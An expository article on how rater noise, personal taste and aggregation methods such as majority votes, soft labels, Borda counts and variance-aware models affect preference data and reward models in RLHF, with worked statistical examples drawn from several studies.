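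A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app is better evidence of individual inconsistency. The average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people scored the two questions more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Inconsistency may therefore be common mainly where people are unsure whether a request is harmful. But the two app questions differ, since only the first specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses.

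The paper also reports a survey of 15 people who scored two such pairs in different wordings. Their scores shifted significantly for one pair but not the other, which is too little evidence to change the overall conclusion.

### Inconsistency and judgments of harm

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and inconsistency and average harm score correlated at −0.65 across raters. If this is right, noise in harm ratings doesn't cancel out, because the least reliable raters lower the average harm score.

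This analysis measures inconsistency differently from the earlier ones. The researchers had three language models assign the prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater who had scored at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts by the same rater}}$$

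A low value means the rater treats all prompts on a theme alike. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should score them differently.

Two invented raters with perfectly stable views show how this can produce the reported result. They score five prompts about violence, from moderate to extreme, and five harmless requests for information. The strict rater gives 100 to every violent prompt and 0 to the rest, for an average of 50. These scores don't vary within either theme, so the strict rater's inconsistency is 0. The lenient rater gives 100 to the two most extreme prompts and 0 to the rest, for an average of 20. This rater's scores vary more across the violent prompts than across a random selection, so their inconsistency on that theme is above 1. The correlation of −0.65 may therefore partly reflect where people draw the line between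 harmful and harmless.

The measure also seems to reflect individual raters only slightly. In the paper's own statistical model, the rater accounts for only about 11% of the variance in inconsistency (0.008), the theme for about half (0.036) and the residual for the rest (0.026). Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a developer can't screen out inconsistent people in advance. This variance split is also a reason to doubt that removing people is the right remedy.

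The abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, 17 is about 11% of them, and the combined 28 is 18.7%. The published figure thus appears to combine the results of two opposite filters, and a developer who removed the inconsistent half would see the majority change for about 11% of prompts.

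Some of these reversals would occur with any filter. If the remaining raters score prompts several points higher on average, prompts just below 50 will move above it. Dividing the raters at random would also change some majorities, and the paper does not report how many. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

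The paper's general warning is sound, although its numbers are weak. A single label cannot show whether the rater had a preference, and the reversals in the 44 identical cases are too large to ignore. However, the percentages are not estimates of noise in preference labels.

### Stress as a possible cause of shifting choices

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that working conditions could also change what raters prefer. Some data labelers spend long periods reading about violence, abuse or suicide, often for low pay and with little support. The paper suggests that this strain may lead them to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to practical help.

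In the paper's model, strain affects a fraction $f$ of the labels and changes the probability of choosing one response by $\delta$. The overall probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. If strain affects 20% of labels and shifts the probability by 15 percentage points, a response that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%. The reward model then rates it about 0.12 points higher than its rival. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this advantage. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

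Such a shift could look like stable taste in a retest, and it could also look like a shared preference. If a difficult work schedule affects everyone at a labeling company in the same way, their labels agree more. High agreement and high retest rates therefore would not rule out such a shift.

The hypothesis remains untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and direct evidence from people who rank responses is limited, according to the paper. Only one of the hypothesis's five predictions is about raters. It predicts that they will like validating responses more as they are exposed to more disturbing content, but testing this requires records that companies have not published. The other four predictions are about the behavior of finished models, which could be warm and validating for other reasons, such as because the developer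 chose to make them so.

Researchers could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning raters to a session of distressing or neutral material, then having both groups judge the same pairs of responses. A difference between the groups would then be unlikely to come from differences in the people, and it could not come from differences in the pairs they saw.

### Combining the two rates

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how closely annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier scores, though they judged similarity rather than preference. Annotators scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. For overall similarity, two annotators' scores correlated at 0.467. Every repeated score was within one point of the original.

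Even one-point changes can add substantial noise on a five-point scale. If no score changes by more than one point, the average squared change is at most 1, so the retest correlation is at least $1 - 1/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the correlation is between 0.65 and 1. The shared part would then be 47%, the personal part between 19% and 53%, and noise at most 35%. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the personal part could be as low as 3%. We would need the actual retest correlation to separate the personal part from noise.

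For preferences, the only option is to combine rates from different studies, as the next table does purely for illustration. The shared part comes from four groups of raters, and the retest rate comes from the memory study. Noise is 46% using the published retest rate (68%) and 25% using the rate with a generous allowance for ties (77%).

| Source of the shared part | Shared | Personal, with 68% retest agreement | Personal, with 77% retest agreement |
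|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 27% | 27% | 48% |
| HelpSteer2 | 39% | 15% | 36% |
| OpenAI's training labelers | 65% | −12% | 10% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 89% | −35% | −14% |

The negative values are impossible, because in this model two people cannot agree with each other more than each agrees with themselves. They arise because the studies used different people, prompts and rules for selecting labels. These differences also affect the positive values, which are easier to mistake for findings. Even within a single data set, the personal part can double or more depending on how one counts ties in a retest of ten people.

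### The data that would settle it

A usable study would have the same raters judge the same pairs, then judge them again days later. It would swap the order of the two responses in half of the repeats to detect position bias, record ties separately, and publish every label with an anonymous code for the rater. It would also report agreement before removing labels that disagree.

The study could be fairly small. In simulations for ratings of faces, about 60 raters and 30 faces gave reasonable estimates of the variance components, and the estimates became stable with more than two rounds of ratings. If 60 people each judged 30 pairs three times, they would produce 5,400 labels. At 50 cents per label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example, the labels would cost $2,700. Choices carry less information than scores, so a study of preferences would need more than 30 pairs. It would also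 need separate sets for different kinds of prompt, since the split may differ greatly between programming questions and moral dilemmas.

Developers could also have raters label some items twice during normal labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If raters make the same choice 76% of the time, 500 repeats would estimate the overall rate to within about 4 percentage points. The 15 to 20 repeats the paper recommends per rater are enough to find people who answer at random, but they estimate any one person's rate only to within about 19 points.

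Some of the necessary data may already exist. The 12 students in the crossed study by Li and colleagues each scored all 150 items three times, on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. An analyst could convert the scores to one scale and calculate how consistent each student was. The paper reports this kind of consistency for six language models but not for the students. Changing the scale would add some inconsistency, so the result would be an upper limit on the noise in a retest that kept the same scale.

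Repeated choices would still reveal only the proportions of the three parts. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for reward models that estimate both an average reward and a spread for each response. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same, so choices alone cannot determine the actual values. They solve this by adding judgments of whether each response exceeds a low standard and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1, and a response passes the first in 90% of judgments and the second in 50%. Under a normal distribution, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation about 0.78. In their experiments, they took these judgments from other AI models because existing preference data sets seldom include them.

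## How many raters it takes to average out personal taste

Developers can reduce the effect of personal taste on labels by asking more people, even if they don't know how large that effect is, because noise and differences in taste both partly cancel in an average. They can either give the same pair of responses to several raters and combine their answers, or give each pair to one rater and leave the averaging to the reward model, which learns from everyone's labels.

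### Several raters for each pair

In the earlier worked example, the shared component made up a third of a comparison, personal taste 40% and noise 27%. Averaging the judgments of $k$ raters leaves the shared component as it is and divides the variance of the rest by $k$. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The previous section used it in reverse to estimate a single student's reliability from that of a panel of 12. If a single rater's reliability is 0.33, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.60, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.82.

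The raters have to be different people. If one rater judges the same pair three times, only the noise shrinks, and the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Even unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.45. Two people who judge the pair once each give a reliability of 0.50.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, estimated how many raters preference data needs. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two AI responses, and had people score every response from 1 to 100. Half of the participants read the responses and half listened to them. One reader's scores had a reliability of 0.24, while the average score from about nine readers had a reliability of 0.74. For listeners, the figures were 0.31 and 0.81. The nine-rater figures are projections, calculated from the single-rater ones with the formula above. The single-rater figure for readers is uncertain,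 with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.30. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a developer would need 15 readers at the low end and 8 at the high end.

The table applies the formula to some of the agreement figures from earlier sections.

| Source of the single-rater figure | One rater | Three raters | Nine raters | Raters needed for 0.75 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broukhim and colleagues, readers | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 10 | 29 |
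| MultiPref | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 9 | 25 |
| Worked example | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 6 | 18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 5 | 15 |
| OpenAI's training labelers | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2 | 5 |

These numbers assume that raters report how strongly they prefer a response. Labels that record only which response a rater chose contain less information. When two raters' private judgments correlate at 0.33, their choices, coded as 0 or 1, correlate at only 0.22. At that correlation, the average of three votes has a reliability of 0.45, and the average of nine has 0.71.

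The single-rater figure is usually a rough estimate, so a careful team plans for a lower one. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings made by language models, set a target of 0.75 and ran a pilot with 30 drawings. Based on the pilot's best estimate, about seven creativity ratings per drawing would have been enough, but the team used the lower end of the estimated range and collected 12.

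### One label per pair

Test sets need reliable labels for individual items, but training data may not. A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of pairs, so a fixed budget may be better spent on covering more pairs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading labels across many items with concentrating them on fewer, using dialogues that people had labeled for emotion. Spreading them did better at all 15 budget sizes, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. A second extra label on the same item also helped less than the first. In one collection of dialogues, the first reduced prediction error by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. According to the paper, these results may not hold for every project, and they come from emotion labels rather than preference labels.

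With one label per pair, training the reward model implicitly averages over raters. A simple case shows how well this works. Liu and colleagues describe a basic reward model in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and training amounts to a logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses. Suppose the only feature is length. Let $d$ be the difference in length between the responses in a pair, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Rater $j$ has a personal weight $w_j$ for length. Across all possible raters, these weights have mean $w$, which the developer wants to learn, and variance $\tau^2$.

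When a choice is fairly close, the Bradley–Terry probability that rater $j$ picks the first response is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} w_j d$. Code the choice as $c = 1$ for the first response and $c = 0$ for the second, and define $y = 4(c - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Then

$$y = w_j d + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Its variance, $\sigma^2$, is about 4, because a nearly even choice has a variance of ¼ and multiplying by 4 increases the variance 16 times. With $N$ labels, the least-squares estimate of the weight is approximately the average of $d \times y$:

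$$\hat{w} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n y_n \approx \sum_j s_j w_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n \varepsilon_n$$

Here $s_j$ is rater $j$'s share of the labels. The model therefore learns the average taste of the people who happened to label the data, plus an error from the randomness of individual choices. If $m$ raters give equal numbers of labels, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{w}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

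Suppose $\tau^2 = 0.25$ and 40 raters give 100,000 labels. If raters are indifferent to length on average, a rater whose weight on length is one standard deviation above the average picks the longer of two responses about 62% of the time when their lengths differ by one standard deviation. The rater term is 0.25/40 = 0.00625 and the label term is 4/100,000 = 0.00004, so the rater term is about 150 times as large.

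| Raters | Labels | Rater term | Label term | Standard error of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.00625 | 0.0004 | 0.082 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 0.00625 | 0.00004 | 0.079 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 0.00625 | 0.000004 | 0.079 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.000625 | 0.0004 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.000625 | 0.00004 | 0.026 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 40 people barely reduces the error, while using ten times as many people cuts it by about two-thirds. The error is smaller with 400 people and 10,000 labels in total than with 40 people and a million. The two terms are equal when each rater has given $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ labels, which is only 16 here.

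The value of $\tau^2$ is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If raters' weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the rater term would still be about six times the label term. Real reward models are nonlinear and have many features, but *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound that also does not shrink to zero when only the number of labels per rater grows.

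A reward error of 0.079 changes the probability of a close choice by only about two percentage points, but the last stage of training can enlarge the effect. In the idealized calculation in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an extra reward of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of producing one response over another by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an error of 0.079 in a response's favor more than doubles the odds of producing it.

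If labels were the only cost, it would be best to get each one from a different person. In practice, developers also have to recruit and train raters, and they need many labels from each rater to notice carelessness, so small teams remain common. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labeling for that family of reward models, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that rate, 20 people would pass the point of 16 labels each, based on the invented values above, within about a day. Training may make annotators' tastes more alike and so reduce $\tau^2$, though it can also teach them all the same habit.

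### When a few people give most of the labels

Raters seldom give equal numbers of labels. In the general case, the rater term is $\tau^2 \sum_j s_j^2$, so an uneven pool averages out taste as well as an even pool of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

people. This is the effective number of raters. If 20 people give 80% of the labels, each has a share of 4%, and their squared shares add up to 0.032. If another 180 people give the remaining 20%, their squared shares add only about 0.0002. The pool has 200 members but an effective number of about 31.

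Anthropic's early data was uneven in this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the company reviewed its most active workers. However many occasional workers supplied the rest, the effective number of raters could not exceed about 31. It could easily be lower, since the busiest 20 probably did not contribute equally. If one of them gave 20% of all the labels and the other 19 split the remaining 60% equally, it would be about 17.

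A developer who knows who gave each label can correct some of this by giving every rater the same total weight. In the example with 200 people and 100,000 labels, this reduces the standard error of the weight for length from 0.090 to 0.038. The label term increases because the estimate relies more on people who gave only about 110 labels each, but the rater term falls by much more. The correction can make the estimate worse if the occasional raters are careless or answer at random.

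The effective number of raters also falls when raters resemble one another. Suppose that 1,000 people give one label each and work in five groups of 200, perhaps at five labeling companies. If shared conditions give labels from the same group a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is multiplied by the Kish design effect, $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of a group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses this example with $\rho = 0.1$, which gives a design effect of 20.9 and makes the 1,000 labels equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Adding more people to the same five groups would never raise that number above 50. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label preferences, and it could be much smaller.

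Analyses that ignore which rater gave which label will underestimate how many raters are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated statistical tests for evaluating AI models, with and without tracking raters across items. Tracking them raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings.

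### What more raters cannot remove

The formulas describe how closely a sample of raters matches the population it comes from. If that population differs from the model's users, the difference adds a third term to the expected squared error:

$$(w_{\text{pool}} - w_{\text{users}})^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If people who sign up for labeling work value length 0.2 more than users do, the new term is 0.04, more than six times the rater term for 40 people. Recruiting 4,000 people through the same website would leave it at 0.04.

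Adding more raters doesn't average out the effect of instructions they all receive. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest, which moved everyone's choices in a direction the company wanted. An instruction that accidentally favors long answers would also shift everyone's choices, and that bias would remain in the average.

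*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares questions that a developer might ask raters about the same response. Raters apply the developer's rules to answer "Which best fits company policy?" but guess at other people's views to answer "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A third question is whether the system should be able to produce the response at all. The same rater could reasonably answer these questions differently. Adding raters makes the answer to the chosen question more precise, but doesn't help determine whether the developer chose the right question.

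Preferences can also depend on whether raters read a response or hear it. When Broukhim and colleagues averaged the scores of about nine readers and about nine listeners, the two groups favored the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts. Some of the mismatch is leftover noise, because the reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81 are for scores of separate responses, and the difference between two answers to one prompt is probably less reliable. But listening also changed preferences on some prompts in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, so adding more readers would not show what listeners prefer.

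### Majority votes and soft labels

When raters disagree, the result also depends on how the developer combines their labels. In an example adapted from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the students who qualify.

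Suppose that ten raters compare three answers. Answer A gives general advice, B adds a paragraph about the grant, and C is entirely about the grant. These are the raters' private scores, which the developer never sees:

| | A: general advice | B: advice and grant | C: grant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-income raters | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Four low-income raters | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 4.0 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

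The developer sees only the choices. Six of ten raters choose A over B, six choose A over C, and all ten choose B over C. The common ways of combining these choices produce different rankings.

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A, B, C |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on separate or soft labels | B, A, C |
| Variance-aware model, ranked by average reward | A, B, C |
| Variance-aware model, ranked cautiously | B, C, A |
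| Average of the private scores | B, C, A |

A majority vote records A as the winner over B and over C. The four low-income raters leave no trace in those two labels.

Taking the majority vote of a larger panel inflates the fitted reward gap. Suppose 60% of the population prefers one kind of answer across many similar prompts. If a single random rater labels each pair, that kind of answer wins 60% of the labels, and the gap is 0.41. With a majority vote of three raters, it wins 65% and the gap is 0.61. With nine raters, it wins 73% and the gap is 1.01, although nobody's preferences have changed.

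The same arithmetic helps when one answer is correct. If each rater has a 60% chance of identifying the accurate response, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of nine raters is right 73% of the time. Coyne therefore bases the choice of method on what the labels are for. A majority vote can make sense when raters report on facts or stand in for the developer, whose own preferences are the target. If the developer wants to know what a community finds acceptable, the percentage should be reported as the result. Coyne also considers raters who have a right to decide as representatives of the public. Such people usually settle disagreements by majority rule, but this is easier to justify when those who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. In the college example, the same four people could lose every vote about money.

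A developer can train on the share of raters who preferred a response, known as a soft label, instead of the majority vote. If six of ten raters prefer A to B, the soft label for A over B is 0.6. In a Bradley–Terry model, training on this soft label gives the same result as training on the ten separate choices, because the training objective adds up the labels.

The minority's labels now reduce the reward gap between two responses, but the majority's choice still gets the higher reward, and a language model trained to maximize reward will move toward it. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap.

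A soft label from a small panel is also imprecise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the share of $m$ randomly chosen raters who prefer a response equals the population share $p$ on average, with a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. When $p$ is 60%, the standard error is 28 percentage points with three raters, 16 with nine and 5 with a hundred. These errors average out over many pairs in training, so they matter less there than when measuring how divided people are about one response.

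### Pooled choices and the Borda count

With more than two responses, a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's choices doesn't always favor the majority's choice. In the college example, the best fit puts B's reward 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's. It predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% chose A. A single reward per response cannot reproduce all three results, so the best fit only approximates them.

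Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this compromise follows a known voting rule, the Borda count. Each response's score is the share of raters who choose it over an alternative, averaged across all the alternatives. A scores (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.60, B scores (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.70, and C scores (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.20. If every pair is equally likely to appear in the data, the fitted rewards always rank the responses in the order of these scores.

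The rule helps the minority here because B is acceptable to everyone, while A comes last for four people. But this depends on which responses the developer compares. Without C in the data, A beats B by 60% to 40%, and the model puts A ahead by 0.41, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

Pooled choices also leave out how strongly raters prefer one response to another. A ranks above C, although C has the higher average score, because the choices show only that four raters prefer C, not that they find A almost useless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled choices give the same order as average scores if the differences between raters follow the same distribution for every response. The college example violates this condition because raters disagree much more about A than about B or C. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the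 order of average scores from choices alone. They don't consider average scores a perfect standard, because a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

Raters can also manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If three of the six high-income raters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's average share falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and A wins with 0.60. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes having raters assign probabilities to the answers and imposing costs designed to make honest reporting their best strategy. Hired raters who never see the finished model have little reason to manipulate it, but users who rate a product they rely on might have one, whether they act alone or as an organized group.

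### Variance-aware reward models

A variance-aware reward model estimates two numbers for each response, an average reward $\mu$ and a spread $s$. In the version with normal distributions, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread is meant to capture disagreement, so it should not shrink to zero as the data grows.

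Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, this one can match all three results in the college example almost exactly. It gives A an average of 0.25 and a spread of 1. B and C get averages near 0 and almost no spread, with B slightly above C. With these values, A beats a fixed value of 0 in 60% of comparisons, which matches its win rate in the example.

The model's output thus shows that A is the disputed response, but A still wins if the developer uses only the average reward, as it does by majority vote. To protect the minority, the developer has to penalize spread, for example by ranking responses by the reward each would exceed 90% of the time. That value is about −1.03 for A and close to 0 for B and C. Penalizing spread can also give a few people a near-veto over a response that most others like, even if their objection is a poor one.

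Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this approach on Anthropic's data, in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They removed the information about which was which, then measured the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average rewards}}{\text{variance of the average rewards} + \text{average squared spread}}$$

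This share is similar to the shared component in the additive model. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture reflects the conflicting standards behind the combined labels.

On jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training, a standard reward model trained on the mixture ranked a harmful response above a safe one 25% of the time. The rate for the variance-aware model was 31% when it used average rewards and 20% when it used a very cautious ranking. With the same change, a variant that estimates a full distribution of rewards went from 32% to 13%. The cautious ranking produced the improvement, since both models did worse than the standard one without it. Accuracy on helpfulness was 68% for the standard model and 66% for both cautious versions. The conflict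 in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about differences in raters' taste.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single ranking with a small set of reward models. They are trained so that, for each pair, the share of models (by weight) that prefer a response matches the share of raters who do. The college example needs only two models, one that ranks the answers A, B, C with a weight of 60% and one that ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 40%. The company can train a chatbot with each model, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

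This gives the minority its own model. The method needs only the share of raters on each side, not their identities. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models required depends on the desired accuracy, not the number of raters. But different mixtures of opinion can produce the same shares, so the models may not correspond to real groups of people. If the company picks a chatbot at random, a low-income student still has a 60% chance of getting the answer that leaves out the grant.

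## Models that estimate each rater separately

Adding raters averages out their differences without showing what those are. If developers know which rater gave each label, they can estimate how each rater affects the labels. The simplest models estimate how strict a rater is, and more complex ones estimate what kinds of responses a rater likes.

### Severity and use of the scale

Educational testers often need to compare essays that different people marked. One of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in a 1989 thesis, building on Georg Rasch's 1960 model of test answers. It predicts the odds that a rater gives one score rather than the score just below it. For response $n$, quality $i$ (such as accuracy), rater $j$ and score $k$,

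$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how good the response is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on that quality, and $\rho_j$ is rater $j$'s severity. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ is that rater's particular reluctance to go from score $k-1$ to score $k$.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, and every term besides quality and severity is zero. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds of a 7 rather than a 6 are 2, so a 7 is about 7.4 times as likely as a 6. For a strict rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are zero, so the two scores are equally likely.

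The thresholds capture how each rater uses the scale. Someone who avoids 1s and 7s has a low threshold between 1 and 2 and a high one between 6 and 7, so that person's thresholds are far apart. The model has no term for a rater's liking for a particular response, so it treats personal taste, like noise, as part of the randomness in the scores.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to OpenAI's data on summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers, several kinds of language model and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

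Only 371 summaries had ratings from at least two people. For these, agreement measured by weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters gave many 7s. The model identified three raters as fairly strict, and one of them also tended to use the middle of the scale.

The correction changed the ranking of the systems. By average score, T5 came first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Raters don't account for all of this change, because a simpler Rasch model without rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second.

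The study's design casts doubt on Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's conclusion that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a strict rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a joint one. Each model sets its own zero point, so a quality of 1 for one system may not equal a quality of 1 for another. The new ranking is weak evidence about which system was best, and the researchers call their results a proof of concept.

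The three strict raters, the ones who did not give mostly 7s, may have scored lower because they noticed faults that the others missed. The Rasch model would still treat their lower scores as severity and correct for them.

### Offset, slope and shrinkage

The method that Raj calls PEBS, for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, adjusts a reward model's predictions to each rater's use of the scale. It first trains one reward model on everyone's preferences. For each rater $j$, it then fits a straight line that converts the reward $r$ into the rater's scores:

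$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_{ji} + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is high for lenient raters and low for strict ones. The slope $\alpha_j$ is how many points the rater's score rises when the reward rises by one. Finally, because a line through a few scores is unreliable, the method pulls each rater's offset and slope toward the population average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For the offset, the formula is

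$$\hat\beta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat\beta_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true offsets across raters and $V_j$ is the error variance of this rater's estimate. The estimated offsets vary more than the true ones because they contain error. The method therefore estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the estimates.

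Raj's figures for the 100-point scores in PRISM show how this works. The offsets have a variance of about 116, and a single score differs from the line by about 23.5 points, a variance of 552. A rater with six scores therefore has an error variance of 552/6 = 92, and the weight is 116/(116 + 92), or about 0.56. If the rater's six scores average 20 points above what the population line predicts, the method raises its predictions for this rater by about 11 points.

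The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of scores. The last three columns give the typical error in the offset for three approaches: treating every rater as average, using only the rater's own scores, and shrinking.

| Scores from the rater | Weight | Correction if the scores average 20 points high | Error if treated as average | Error with own scores only | Error with shrinkage |
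|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 7.7 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 144 | 0.97 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In theory, shrinkage gives the smallest error in every row of the table. But Raj found that it did worse than fitting a single line for everyone when raters had given three scores, and better from five scores on. The table covers only the offset, and a slope estimated from three points is probably too erratic for the formula to handle well. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 scores per rater to match the single line.

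The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants, who had given between 6 and 144 scores each. Raj measured how far the predictions were from scores held back from the fitting:

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without correction | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Correcting only the offset reduced it by 7.46%, and correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction helped even when Raj scrambled the rewards so they contained no information about the responses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting for how high each person tends to score, and little from adjusting for how strongly they react to a better response.

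A rater's offset in PRISM can reflect more than the rater's severity, because participants write their own prompts. Someone who asks easy questions may get good answers and give high scores, which would look like leniency if the reward model underrates those answers. This hardly matters for predicting the same person's scores, but it matters if a developer wants to subtract leniency and compare the responses. Some of the gain also depends on the conversation, since the reduction in error fell to 5.88% when Raj tested the method on entire held-out conversations.

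### Why the correction cannot change a choice

PEBS does not improve predictions of which response a person will choose. For two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the difference between the corrected scores is

$$(\alpha_j r_1 + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j r_2 + \beta_j) = \alpha_j (r_1 - r_2)$$

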